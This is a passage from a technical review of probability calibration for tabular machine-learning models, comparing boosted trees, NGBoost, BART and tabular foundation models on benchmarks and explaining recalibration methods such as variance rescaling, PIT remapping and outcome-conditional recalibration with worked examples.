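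Manokhin and Grønhaug tested corrections on 30 yes-or-no tasks. Platt scaling improved the log loss in 49.8% of cases and beta calibration in 67.1%. Isotonic regression made it slightly worse on average. Venn–Abers prediction, which runs isotonic regression with the new case counted once as a yes and once as a no, gave the largest average improvement, 14.2%. CatBoost, one of the best models before correction, usually got worse when corrected. This may be partly because the corrected models were trained on fewer cases, since some cases were set aside for calibration.

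Berta and colleagues ran a larger test, with nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset. Of these, 832 had yes-or-no outcomes and used standard models such as forests, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Smooth correction functions did better than those that sort predictions into bins. For outcomes with more than two classes, one can correct each class against the rest and rescale the results to sum to one, but methods designed for several classes did better when there were many classes.

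### XGBoost against tabular foundation models

Zhao and colleagues also compared models on 160 classification datasets with two to ten classes. They used five random splits of each, with at most 10,000 cases divided equally between training and test. Their main ECE looks only at the most probable class and compares its stated probability with how often it is right, using 15 bins with about equal numbers of cases. Six of the 16 models, with medians over the datasets:

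| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Mean ECE rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 90.2% | 0.153 | 0.018 | 5.3 |
| TabICLv2 | 89.9% | 0.158 | 0.021 | 6.3 |
| TabDPT 1.1 | 89.3% | 0.162 | 0.027 | 10.9 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 88.3% | 0.181 | 0.029 | 10.4 |
| XGBoost, fixed settings | 88.1% | 0.190 | 0.032 | 11.7 |
| BART | 88.0% | 0.189 | 0.045 | 11.3 |

All 11 tabular foundation models had better mean ranks than XGBoost on accuracy and the Brier score. (This Brier score sums over the classes, so with two classes it is twice the earlier one.) On the ECE, all but TabDPT 1.1, an older model, ranked ahead of tuned XGBoost.

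The differences in ECE are small in absolute terms, and part of each value is noise. Even a perfectly calibrated model with confidences near 90% would have an ECE of about 0.013 with 5,000 test cases and 0.029 with 1,000. ECE depends more on the dataset than on the model. Across the middle half of the datasets, it ranges from 0.015 to 0.060 for tuned XGBoost and from 0.008 to 0.050 for TabPFN-3.5. Calibration was worst where similar cases often belonged to different classes, which fits the German credit result.

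The comparison also puts XGBoost at somewhat of a disadvantage. A fifth of its training data was held out to choose the number of boosting rounds, while the foundation models used all of it, and no Platt scaling or similar correction was applied. XGBoost is also not representative of all boosted trees. In the test by Manokhin and Grønhaug, CatBoost had the second-best average rank on log loss among 21 methods, at 3.8, behind TabICL at 2.5 and slightly ahead of an older TabPFN.

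### Rare classes and resampling

If only 2% of patients have some complication, modelers often balance the training data by dropping most of the patients without it or by giving more weight to those with it. Suppose we keep a fraction $\beta$ of the patients without the complication. The odds of a complication in the remaining data are $1/\beta$ times the true odds at every feature value, so a model that learns them perfectly overstates every risk. Giving patients with the complication $1/\beta$ times the weight has the same effect.

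For a balanced sample, $\beta$ is $1/49$, and a patient with the average risk of 2% gets a stated probability of 50%. The distortion is easy to undo on paper. If $p_s$ is the stated probability, the true one is

$$p=\frac{\beta\,p_s}{\beta\,p_s+1-p_s},$$

so a stated 80% means 7.5%.

The formula assumes that the model is calibrated for the balanced data. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) reports that the formula can fail for random forests trained on undersampled data, and for balanced random forests, which draw a balanced sample for each tree. The pull of forest probabilities towards the middle is enough to cause serious errors. For example, a patient whose probability in the balanced data is 99% has a true risk of 67%, but if the forest predicts 92%, the formula gives 19%.

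The formula also fails for SMOTE, a popular method that creates artificial positive cases between existing ones. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested two tree ensembles on five datasets and found that the formula corrected the miscalibration caused by undersampling but not by SMOTE, because the artificial cases change where the positives lie as well as how many there are. SMOTE harmed calibration little, while the harm from undersampling grew steeply as the positive class became rarer.

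Platt scaling or isotonic regression can learn the correction instead, provided the calibration set has the original class frequencies. But the review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reports simulations with several learning algorithms in which recalibration did not always repair the probabilities, and models trained without balancing were calibrated at least as well in every scenario. The problem is easy to overlook because none of the 71 empirical studies in the review reports a calibration measure.

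Changing the decision threshold is usually better than altering the data, because it finds the rare cases without distorting the probabilities. If a preventive check costs $C$ and avoids a complication that would cost $50C$, a hospital should check every patient whose risk exceeds 2%.

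## How well calibrated the distributions are in tests

Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *ScoringBench*, point out that the leading benchmarks for tabular data judge regression models almost entirely by their point predictions. Direct tests of calibration are rarer. The results in this section are for models with no recalibration or conformal step after training. NGBoost appears in more of these tests than any other tree model, and its prediction intervals are too narrow on some datasets and too wide on others.

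### NGBoost on eleven datasets

Santos and colleagues used NGBoost as one of the baselines for their own method. They split each of 11 datasets at random 50 times, with 60% of the cases for training and 15% for testing. (The remaining 25% served only to correct the models.) Here is the average coverage of NGBoost's uncorrected 90% intervals:

| Dataset | Cases | Features | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
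| Airfoil noise | 1,503 | 5 | 88.3% |
| Red wine ratings | 1,599 | 11 | 83.2% |
| STAR (pupils' test scores) | 2,161 | 39 | 83.7% |
| White wine ratings | 4,898 | 11 | 88.0% |
| Power plant output | 9,568 | 4 | 89.5% |
| Electrical grid | 10,000 | 12 | 93.2% |
| Bike rentals | 10,886 | 18 | 94.6% |
| Use of medical care | 15,785 | 139 | 93.9% |
| Superconductors | 21,263 | 81 | 91.9% |
| Wave energy | 54,007 | 98 | 94.9% |
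| GPU computing times | 241,600 | 15 | 93.2% |

The margins of error are all below one percentage point because there are 50 splits. A single split of the red wine data has only 240 test cases, so its coverage would have a standard error of 2.4 points.

Coverage is below 90% on all five datasets with fewer than 10,000 cases and above 90% on the other six. The rank correlation between dataset size and coverage is 0.76, but nearly all of it comes from the difference between these two groups. Among the six larger datasets, the correlation is −0.14, and coverage is the same with 241,600 cases as with 10,000.

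The two wine datasets are the best evidence that dataset size itself affects coverage. They have the same features and the same kind of outcome, but the white wine data have three times as many cases, and their coverage is 4.8 points higher. Size is not the only factor, because coverage is 5.1 points higher for the airfoil data than for the red wine data, which have slightly more cases. The airfoil data also have fewer features, and an airfoil's sound level is presumably much more predictable than people's opinions of wine, so there is less random variation for the trees to overfit.

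NGBoost's intervals are too narrow on small datasets at least partly because its spread leaves out model error, which is largest when data are scarce. If this were the only problem on the red wine data, and the errors were normal, the variance of the model error would have to be about 43% of the noise variance to bring coverage down to 83%. That seems like a lot for 11 features and 959 training cases, so I expect NGBoost also underestimates the noise.

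Wine ratings are whole numbers, so a model can improve its log score by concentrating density on those values. Training stopped after 30 rounds without improvement, which should have limited memorization but may not have prevented it.

The intervals on the larger datasets may be wide because training ended too early, as in the earlier example where coverage was 97% after 300 rounds. Another possible explanation is that bike rentals and medical visits have long right tails. A normal distribution can overcover such outcomes even when its mean and standard deviation are exactly right. For example, if the logarithm of the outcome is normal with a standard deviation of 1, that normal distribution's 90% interval for the outcome contains 95% of outcomes, and every miss is above it.

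Poor coverage at a single level could come from either the wrong distribution family or poor training. Counting misses below and above the intervals separately would help tell these causes apart, because there is no obvious reason for undertraining alone to put all the misses on one side.

### Days at home after surgery

The New Zealand study by Roesler and colleagues has a much larger test set, with 168,750 patients. The outcome, days at home, has spikes at 0 and 89 and a long lower tail, with only a tenth of patients at 78 days or fewer. NGBoost's PIT histogram had a hump in the middle, and its 60% intervals contained about 90% of outcomes.

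An example shows how this can happen even if the predicted mean and standard deviation are right. Suppose 95% of similar patients spend an average of 85 days at home, with a standard deviation of 1.5 days. The other 5% have a serious complication and spend an average of 50 days at home, with a standard deviation of 15 days. The overall mean is 83.3 days and the standard deviation is 8.5 days. A normal distribution with these values has a 60% interval from 76.1 to 90.4 days, which contains 95% of outcomes. Its 95% interval contains 96% of outcomes, so coverage is nearly correct at that level despite being far too high at the 60% level.

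The upper end of this 60% interval is also beyond the maximum of 89 days. Roesler and colleagues attribute the hump to NGBoost's unbounded distributions, which put some probability below 0 and above 89, leaving too little near the limits and too much in the centre. Roesler and colleagues clipped the predictions and intervals to the possible range, which makes the intervals look sensible but does not correct the shape of the distributions. The example suggests that skewness also contributes to the hump, since a few very bad outcomes are enough to inflate the standard deviation for everyone.

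Their own model, OrdBoost, does not assume a family of distributions. It divides the outcome into 12 bins, with single days at the top, where most patients are, and wider ranges such as 1 to 30 days lower down. Eleven boosted classifiers each estimate the probability that the outcome is at or below the upper limit of one bin. Because the classifiers are trained separately, these estimates can fall as the limit rises, and isotonic regression corrects this. Differences between successive corrected estimates give the probability of each bin. Within a bin, every patient gets the same distribution, taken from the training outcomes in that bin.

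For example, if a patient has an 8% probability of at most 79 days and a 20% probability of at most 84, the bin from 80 to 84 days gets 12%. If half of the training outcomes in that bin are at most 83 days, the patient's probability of at most 83 days is 14%.

The results for the two models were:

| Measure | NGBoost | OrdBoost |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 3.86 days | 2.95 days |
| Alpha score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.055 |
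| Average width of 95% intervals | 22 days | 26 days |

Predicting the overall distribution of training outcomes for every patient would have scored a CRPS of about 4.2 days, so NGBoost gained little from the features. Its median predictions were no more accurate than predicting the same median for everyone. This is also partly due to the normal shape, because a normal distribution's median equals its mean, which the bad outcomes pull down. In the example above, the mean is almost two days below the typical outcome.

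OrdBoost is better calibrated, but still not well calibrated. Its 95% intervals contained 97% of outcomes, a gap far too large to be chance with so many patients. Its PIT values are also concentrated toward 1, so patients tended to spend more days at home than it predicted.

Part of that pile-up may come from the way the model handles whole days. OrdBoost's cumulative probability rises steadily between one day and the next, so the PIT value of a patient with exactly 86 days always includes all of the probability for that day. The adjustment for jumps applies only at 0 and 89 days, which leaves out the 78% of patients in between. If a correct model gave 86 days a probability of 15%, the PIT values of patients with that outcome would be 7.5 points too high on average. But the predictions were also too low in the marginal calibration check, which avoids this problem by comparing probabilities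 at whole days, so some of the bias is real.

Calibrated predictions can still be imprecise. For one patient who spent 20 days at home, OrdBoost's 95% interval ran from 0 to 87 days.

The older insurance comparison by Chevalier and Côté is more favourable to parametric boosting. They judged the coverage of XGBoostLSS to be adequate and found that modelling the whole distribution could improve the distributional fit without making point predictions less accurate. Their distribution families, such as the gamma for claim sizes, suited the outcomes much better than a normal distribution suits days at home. This is consistent with the idea that the choice of family caused much of NGBoost's problems in New Zealand, although the outcomes and algorithms differ too much for a direct comparison.

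### XGBoost, BART and foundation models

Zhao and colleagues compared 12 ways of producing distributions on 81 regression datasets. As in their classification tests, they used at most 10,000 cases from each dataset, half of them for training. The table gives medians over the datasets for seven of the models. $R^2$ is the share of the outcome's variance that the point predictions explain, and the CRPS is in units of the outcome's standard deviation. The total coverage error is the gap between overall coverage and 90% plus the gap between held-out worst-slab coverage and 90%.

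| Model | $R^2$ | CRPS | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | Total coverage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.134 | 0.047 | 5.6 points |
| Causilo (foundation model) | 0.89 | 0.143 | 0.046 | 5.0 points |
| TabICLv2 | 0.87 | 0.145 | 0.047 | 5.4 points |
| RealMLP, tuned (ordinary neural network) | 0.85 | 0.168 | 0.078 | 11.3 points |
| BART | 0.85 | 0.195 | 0.089 | 9.8 points |
| XGBoost, tuned | 0.74 | 0.244 | 0.190 | 23.7 points |
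| XGBoost, fixed settings | 0.57 | 0.363 | 0.355 | 34.9 points |

XGBoost had by far the worst calibration. Its intervals were the widest and still contained far too few outcomes. Its low $R^2$ suggests a problem with this particular setup rather than with boosted trees in general, since XGBoost trained to predict means is unlikely to do so much worse than BART.

Zhao and colleagues used an unusual setup in which XGBoost predicted 199 quantiles, from 0.5% to 99.5%, with a separate tree for each quantile in every round. They used the same number of rounds for all the quantiles, at most 256, and chose it using the average pinball loss on held-out cases. Sharing one number of rounds can leave some quantiles undertrained and others overfit.

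The repair for crossing quantiles may have done more damage. Zhao and colleagues replaced each quantile with the largest value predicted at that level or any lower one. In the earlier example, 12, 14 and 11 days become 12, 14 and 14. Unlike sorting, this repair can only raise quantiles. With 199 quantiles, the 5% quantile becomes the largest of 10 estimates, the median the largest of 100, and the 95% quantile the largest of 190. Noisy estimates therefore make the interval wider and too high, and many outcomes could then fall below it.

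The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance supports this explanation. If worst-slab coverage was at least as far from 90% as overall coverage, a total error of 35 points means overall coverage was at least about 73%. Correctly centred normal distributions narrow enough to give 73% coverage would have a distance of only 0.10, not 0.355, so the distributions are probably in the wrong place, not just too narrow. RealMLP used the same quantiles and the same repair but did better, perhaps because one network produces all its quantiles together and they cross less. Tuning XGBoost also nearly halved the distance. The result is a good reason to avoid this quantile setup, but weak evidence about NGBoost, XGBoostLSS or even a model that fits only two quantiles.

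BART, by contrast, covered more than 90% of outcomes at a nominal 90%, and the excess grew at lower nominal levels. Its single noise level could help explain that growth. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 5 days, intervals based on the pooled spread contain 88% of outcomes at a nominal 90%, but 82% at a nominal 80% and 68% at a nominal 50%. The single noise level doesn't explain the excess at 90%, for which long-tailed outcomes are one possible reason, as with NGBoost. BART's worst-slab coverage was close to 90%, but only because its intervals were wide everywhere.

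All seven foundation models that predict distributions had coverage close to the nominal level without correction, and their intervals were much narrower than BART's. The models' median Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances ranged from 0.044 to 0.054. TabPFN-3 and the older TabPFN-2.5 undercovered slightly. TabPFN-3.5 had higher coverage than TabPFN-3 at all four levels tested, with slightly wider intervals.

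Much of the remaining error may be noise from the limited number of test cases. Even a perfectly calibrated model has an average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of about 0.012 with 5,000 test cases and 0.055 with 250. Some of the datasets have only a few hundred cases, half of which are used for testing. The small differences among the foundation models are therefore hard to interpret, but the differences between them and XGBoost are much too large to be explained by this noise.

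The same noise complicates another finding. Zhao and colleagues looked for properties of datasets that are associated with poor calibration, and found that coverage errors were most strongly related to the number of training cases. They recommend checking coverage especially carefully when there are few training cases per feature. This is sensible advice, but in their design a dataset with few training cases also has few test cases, so its measured coverage would tend to be further from 90% even if the model were perfectly calibrated. We therefore can't tell from the correlation how much of the error is miscalibration.

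### Why CRPS rankings are not calibration rankings

Landsgesell and colleagues ranked 51 models on 101 regression datasets, using five-fold cross-validation. In their snapshot of September 8, 2026, the foundation models ExaOneTabular and TabPFN-3 were practically tied for first place on CRPS. The mean ranks of some of the models were:

| Model | CRPS | 90% interval score | Root mean squared error |
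|---|---|---|---|
| ExaOneTabular | 8.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| TabPFN-3 | 8.7 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| TabICLv2 | 14.1 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| CatBoost, quantiles | 36.6 | 40.9 | 33.7 |
| NGBoost, normal | 39.8 | 36.7 | 37.9 |
| XGBoostLSS, normal | 42.1 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| BART | 46.8 | 44.0 | 44.4 |

The gap in rank is large partly because 20 of the 51 entries are versions of TabPFN-2.5 fine-tuned with different scoring rules. A model that ranks below one of them usually ranks below all of them, which adds about 20 places to its rank. The order of the models is therefore more informative than the size of the gaps between their ranks.

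The last column shows why a poor CRPS rank need not mean poor calibration. Root mean squared error depends only on the point predictions, and NGBoost and XGBoostLSS rank nearly as low on it as on CRPS, so less accurate point predictions could account for much of their CRPS deficit. CatBoost's quantile model, by contrast, ranks worse on the interval score (40.9) than on squared error (33.7), which suggests a specific weakness in its outer quantiles.

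CRPS penalizes overconfidence only lightly. The earlier model, which has the right mean but states a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1, has 90% intervals that contain only 81% of outcomes. Its expected CRPS is still 0.570, just 1% worse than the best possible 0.564. A second model lacks a useful feature, so its errors have a standard deviation of 1.2. It states this correctly, and its 90% intervals contain exactly 90% of outcomes, but its expected CRPS is 0.677. Most users would probably be right to prefer the overconfident model, but they would need to correct its intervals first.

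Zhao and colleagues found this kind of disagreement in practice. TabPFN-3.5, which is too new for the September snapshot, had the best mean CRPS rank (2.3) of their 12 models but came fourth on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. When they increased the number of predictions that each foundation model averages from 1 to 32, the median CRPS improved for all seven models, but the median distance improved for only three. Landsgesell and colleagues likewise treat coverage and PIT values as separate diagnostics.

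Their benchmark also limits training to 2,400 cases. They acknowledge that this may favour foundation models, because boosted trees can't benefit from larger datasets. The rankings changed little when they varied the limit on training and test cases together from 1,000 to 8,000. This suggests that the rankings hold for small tables, but it is little evidence about tables with hundreds of thousands of rows. The limit also matters for calibration. A training set of 2,400 cases corresponds to a dataset of 4,000 in the study by Santos and colleagues, a size at which NGBoost's intervals were too narrow. On large tables, its intervals may be too wide.

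### Direction and size of the errors

The table collects the results for uncorrected models. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances are medians over datasets.

| Model | Setting | Direction of error | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGBoost, normal | Five datasets under 10,000 cases (Santos and colleagues) | Too narrow | 90% intervals covered 83% to 89% |
| NGBoost, normal | Six datasets of 10,000 cases or more (Santos and colleagues) | Too wide | 90% intervals covered 92% to 95% |
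| NGBoost, normal | Days at home after surgery (Roesler and colleagues) | Too wide, especially in the centre | 60% intervals covered about 90% |
| OrdBoost | Days at home after surgery (Roesler and colleagues) | Too low and slightly too wide | 95% intervals covered 97% |
| XGBoostLSS | Insurance claims (Chevalier and Côté) | None reported as serious | Coverage judged adequate |
| XGBoost, 199 quantiles | 81 datasets (Zhao and colleagues) | Severe undercoverage, probably from misplaced intervals | Distance 0.355, or 0.190 when tuned |
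| BART | 81 datasets (Zhao and colleagues) | Too wide | Distance 0.089 |
| Seven foundation models | 81 datasets (Zhao and colleagues) | Close to nominal, some slightly narrow | Distance 0.044 to 0.054 |

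## Correcting a distribution by rescaling or remapping it

Many errors in uncorrected distributions follow a regular pattern. For example, a model's predicted standard deviation may be a fifth too small for every patient. One can use a calibration set to find the pattern and then correct new predictive distributions without changing the trees. The simplest correction changes only the width of the distributions, and more flexible ones also change their shape.

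### Rescaling the variance

Variance rescaling replaces each stated variance $\sigma^2$ by

$$\gamma\,\sigma^2+\delta$$

and chooses the constants on held-out data, usually with either $\gamma=1$ or $\delta=0$. In the running example, the model has the right mean but states a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1. Multiplying the variance by $\gamma=1/0.64=1.5625$ corrects this, and coverage of the 90% intervals rises from 81% to 90%. The distribution already had the right shape, so coverage becomes correct at every other level too.

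For normal distributions, the best factor has a simple formula. Let $z$ be a held-out error divided by its stated standard deviation. After rescaling, the average log score is, up to a constant,

$$\tfrac12\log\gamma+\frac{\overline{z^2}}{2\gamma},$$

which is lowest at $\gamma=\overline{z^2}$, the mean of the squared ratios. If the errors really are normal, estimating $\gamma$ from 1,000 held-out cases typically puts the coverage of 90% intervals off by about 0.8 percentage points, and 100 cases put it off by about 2.4. Outliers can do more damage. If one of 100 errors is ten times its stated standard deviation and the others are as large as they should be, $\gamma$ comes out at about 2, and the 90% intervals then contain 98% of ordinary outcomes.

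Multiplying is right when every spread is too small by the same proportion. Adding a constant is better when the model leaves out a source of error that affects all cases about equally. Take the two halves of patients with noise of 1 and 5 days, and suppose the model states these spreads correctly but its predicted means are also off by a standard deviation of 1 day. The true variances are then 2 and 26, and the 90% intervals have this coverage:

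| Correction | Low-noise half | High-noise half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 89% |
| Variance times 1.52 | 85% | 95% |
| Variance plus 1 | 90% | 90% |

### The IBUG experiment

Brophy and Lowd tested variance rescaling in 2022 on 22 datasets, with NGBoost, PGBM, CatBoost's virtual ensembles and their own IBUG. They set aside 20% of the training cases, tried a grid of values for each constant, and kept the one that gave the best held-out score. They then retrained the model on all the training cases. The table counts the datasets on which rescaling made a statistically significant difference over ten folds:

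| Method | CRPS better | CRPS worse | Log score better | Log score worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGBoost | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| PGBM | 13 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| CatBoost | 17 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| IBUG | 13 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The lack of losses is partly by design, because the grid included $\gamma=1$ and $\delta=0$, so the search could always leave the variance unchanged. The gains are still large for a step that takes so little computation. On a dataset of building energy use, IBUG's CRPS fell from 0.481 to 0.143. The factor chosen most often there was 0.1, so the standard deviation of the nearest training cases' outcomes was about three times too large. This fits the earlier point that those outcomes also differ for reasons the boosted model already accounts for.

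The log score improved most for CatBoost. On the concrete data it fell from 684 to 2.8, and the usual correction there was to add a constant to the variance. A few cases with a tiny stated variance can make the average log score much worse, and adding a constant keeps the variance above a minimum. NGBoost's log score improved on only one dataset, presumably because its training already minimizes that score.

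Brophy and Lowd recommend rescaling as a standard step unless a method is already well calibrated. That seems right, but their version can be improved. Their grid had no factors between 1 and 2.5, so multiplying in the running example would have left coverage at 81% or raised it to 96%. A finer search, or the formula above, takes almost no extra computation. They also chose the constant by a score rather than by coverage, and the CRPS changes little with moderate errors in width. Even after rescaling, coverage was off by an average of 28 percentage points across all levels for PGBM on data from a ship's gas turbine, and by about 20 points for IBUG on the superconductor data.

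### What one constant cannot fix

The earlier model predicts a standard deviation of 0.8 for women and 1.25 for men when the true value is 1 for both. The mean of $z^2$ over everyone is 1.10. Multiplying the predicted variance by 1.10 raises coverage from 81% to 83% for women and from 96% to 97% for men. Overall coverage is now almost exactly 90%, but it is still too low for women and too high for men.

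Rescaling also doesn't correct a biased mean. If the mean is 0.3 too high, $\overline{z^2}$ is 1.09, and rescaling widens the 90% intervals slightly so that they contain 90.0% of outcomes. But 7.8% of outcomes fall below the interval and 2.2% above it, so the upper quantile is still too high for planning beds.

A constant factor also leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged. In the earlier example with five training cases in each leaf, the 90% intervals contained 75% of new outcomes. Rescaling by 3, the best factor by the log score, raises this to 92%, but the 50% intervals then contain 61%. The intervals remain miscalibrated because some leaves have a much smaller estimated spread than others by chance, and a single factor scales them all equally.

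The most extreme example is NGBoost on California house prices. After rescaling, its average standard deviation was about $3\times10^{13}$, while the other methods stayed below 0.4. Yet its coverage was off by only 1.4 percentage points on average over the levels. A few cases with enormous standard deviations must have inflated the average while hardly affecting coverage. They also explain why the average CRPS was still around $10^{11}$.

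### Remapping the probabilities

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon proposed a more flexible correction in 2018, often called quantile recalibration. It uses the distribution of held-out PIT values,

$$T(p)=\mathbb{P}\big(F(Y)\le p\big),$$

and replaces the model's cumulative distribution function $F(y)$ by $T(F(y))$. If 15% of outcomes fall below the model's 10% quantile, that quantile becomes the corrected 15% quantile. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, give the short proof that this works. If $T$ is continuous and strictly increasing, the new PIT values satisfy

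$$\mathbb{P}\big(T(F(Y))\le u\big)=\mathbb{P}\big(F(Y)\le T^{-1}(u)\big)=T\big(T^{-1}(u)\big)=u ,$$

so they are uniform.

Suppose the calibration set has only nine patients, with the PIT values in the second column below. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten gaps, and a new PIT value is equally likely to fall in any of them, so the smallest value becomes the corrected 10% point, the next the 20% point, and so on. For a new patient, the model predicts a normal distribution with mean 8 days and standard deviation 2 days:

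| Probability | Held-out PIT value | Model's quantile (days) | Corrected quantile (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| 30% | 0.11 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| 40% | 0.30 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 9.0 | 10.7 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 9.7 | 11.5 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 10.6 | 12.7 |

The corrected 10% quantile, for example, is the model's own 2% quantile. The 80% interval widens from 5.4–10.6 days to 3.9–12.7 days.

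Kuleshov and colleagues estimated $T$ with isotonic regression. In the version that Wessel and Allen describe, the regression changes little, because the share of PIT values up to a given point can never fall as the point rises. The user still has to choose how to interpolate between the points, and this choice affects the density, because the correction multiplies the density by the slope of $T$. With straight lines between the nine points, the slope is 3.3 between PIT values of 0.02 and 0.05 and 0.5 between 0.72 and 0.91, so the corrected density jumps where the lines meet. A smooth estimate of $T$ is therefore better for anyone who needs the log score.

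Remapping can fix faults that rescaling cannot. Given enough calibration cases, it removes the constant bias of 0.3 exactly. It also turns the normal distribution used for exponentially distributed stays into the correct exponential one. In both examples the PIT values have the same distribution for every patient, which is the condition for a single map to correct every patient's predictive distribution.

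The tails are harder to correct. With 1,000 calibration cases, only about ten lie beyond the true 99% quantile, so the corrected 99% quantile is imprecise. Remapping also only redistributes probability within the range where the model already puts some. If a quantile regression forest gives zero probability to stays over 20 days, the corrected forecast does too. *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators* (2026) describes a method for models that return random draws, and without extra smoothing its corrected distribution also puts probability only on the original draws.

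There is also a limit to what any single map can gain. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) shows that the best map is the distribution function of the PIT values, and that the largest possible improvement in the expected log score is

$$\int_0^1 t(u)\,\log t(u)\,du ,$$

where $t$ is the density of the PIT values. This is their divergence from uniformity. For the model with standard deviation 0.8, it is 0.058. For the model that is too narrow for women and too wide for men, it is only 0.007, because the pooled PIT values are nearly uniform. Separate maps for women and men would gain 0.051 on average. The single map leaves coverage of the 90% intervals at 83% and 97%, the same as variance rescaling did.

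### Maps that depend on the features

If the groups are known in advance and large enough, one can simply learn one map for each. Otherwise the map has to depend on the features. *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps* (2026) defines the distribution of PIT values at given features,

$$G(p\mid x)=\mathbb{P}\big(F(Y\mid X)\le p\mid X=x\big).$$

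If the distributions are continuous and the model gives some probability to every possible outcome, $G(F(y\mid x)\mid x)$ is the true distribution at $x$. Knowing $G$ would therefore be enough to calibrate any such model conditional on all features.

Learning $G$ is a classification problem. *Towards instance-wise calibration* (Dey and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for this called Cal-PIT. For each calibration case, it draws several random thresholds between 0 and 1 and records whether the PIT value is at or below each. For a patient with a PIT value of 0.3, thresholds of 0.1, 0.25, 0.6 and 0.8 give no, no, yes and yes. Cal-PIT then trains a model to predict the probability of a yes from the features and the threshold. In the example with women and men, the model should learn that this probability at a threshold of 0.1 is 15% for women and 5.5% for men.

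*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) does this with a boosted-tree classifier. For each case, it trains on eight random thresholds plus 0 and 1, where the answers are fixed. The predicted probability of a yes cannot fall as the threshold rises. The settings are cautious, with at most 40 rounds, 15 leaves per tree and a learning rate of 0.065. The minimum leaf size of 20 is less cautious than it looks, because each case supplies ten rows, so two cases could fill a leaf. After training, the paper applies isotonic regression to the predictions on a grid of 65 thresholds.

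Dey and colleagues prove that coverage approaches the nominal level at each feature value as the calibration set grows, even if the original model never converges to the truth. The proof requires the classifier to learn $G$ at a suitable rate, so the guarantee is weak with many features and a few thousand cases. A good original model should still help in practice, because $G$ is then close to uniform everywhere and the classifier has less to learn.

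In a benchmark on estimating the distances of galaxies, Dey and colleagues found that Cal-PIT was better calibrated for individual cases than all 11 other methods. This result is encouraging but comes from a single application. *Calibrated Multivariate Regression with Localized PIT Mappings* (2024) builds local maps for several outcomes at once. However, simply giving more weight to nearby calibration cases can lose the exact guarantee of average calibration that a single map can have (*Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators*). A map based on only a few dozen similar patients is also noisy.

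### Calibration for chosen outcomes

Some users care mainly about certain outcomes, such as very long stays. Because ordinary coverage is misleading for cases grouped by outcome, Wessel and Allen also condition the forecast on the chosen range. For a range from $a$ to $b$, they use

$$F^{[a,b)}(y)=\frac{F(y)-F(a)}{F(b)-F(a)} .$$

Suppose the model gives a patient a 20% probability of staying more than 10 days and a 5% probability of staying more than 15. If the patient stays 15 days, the conditional PIT value for stays over 10 days is $(0.95-0.80)/0.20=0.75$. If the model is right, these values are uniformly distributed among patients who stay more than 10 days. The second requirement is that the average predicted probability of a stay over 10 days matches the frequency of such stays.

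Their correction, outcome-conditional recalibration, splits the possible outcomes into ranges and learns a separate PIT map within each. It then multiplies each range's probability by its own constant and rescales them to sum to one. With two ranges, this multiplies the odds of a long stay by the same number for every patient. If that number is 1.5, the patient's probability of staying more than 10 days rises from 20% to 27%. If 15 days has a conditional PIT value of 0.75 for this patient, and 60% of long stays have a value of at most 0.75, the probability of more than 15 days becomes $0.27\times0.4$, or 11%.

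Wessel and Allen tested the method on ten datasets with five ranges each. Their base models were a Bayesian linear regression and a neural network; they did not test tree ensembles. The errors reported here are for the linear regression, averaged over the datasets. Each error is 100 times the sum of squared gaps at ten levels, so a value of 1 means a typical gap of about 3 percentage points.

| Correction | Error within the five ranges | Overall error |
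|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 1.43 |
| Single PIT map | 17.7 | 0.24 |
| Map that depends on the forecast | 3.1 | 0.45 |
| Outcome-conditional | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| Outcome-conditional, then single PIT map | 1.3 | 0.18 |

The single map nearly removes the overall error but barely reduces the error within the ranges. On data from a robot arm, it increased that error from 0.34 to 1.21. Outcome-conditional recalibration does far better within the ranges but leaves over three times as much overall error as the single map.

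This trade-off arises because the probabilities of the ranges only have to be right on average. Suppose the model gives half of the patients a 10% probability of a long stay and the other half 30%, while the true probabilities are 30% for the first half and 10% for the second. The average of 20% is right, and the conditional PIT values can be uniform within both ranges, but the top tenth of the ordinary PIT values holds 17% of patients rather than 10%. Applying a single PIT map afterwards corrects the overall calibration but makes calibration within the ranges slightly worse. This looks like a good default.

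Wessel and Allen fitted the corrections to the training data in these tests. They got similar results when they reserved 30% of that data, up to 2,000 cases, for the corrections. Fitting corrections to the training data would be a bad idea with boosted trees, whose errors are much smaller on that data than on new data.

They also corrected a neural network's forecasts of hourly German electricity prices for 2019 and 2020, treating negative prices as one range. The network was already well calibrated overall, but the negative prices it predicted were too extreme. Outcome-conditional recalibration reduced the error among negative prices from 0.061 to 0.005 (not multiplied by 100 here), while a single PIT map gave an error of 0.064. The average CRPS rose from 2.65 to 2.70 euros per megawatt-hour.

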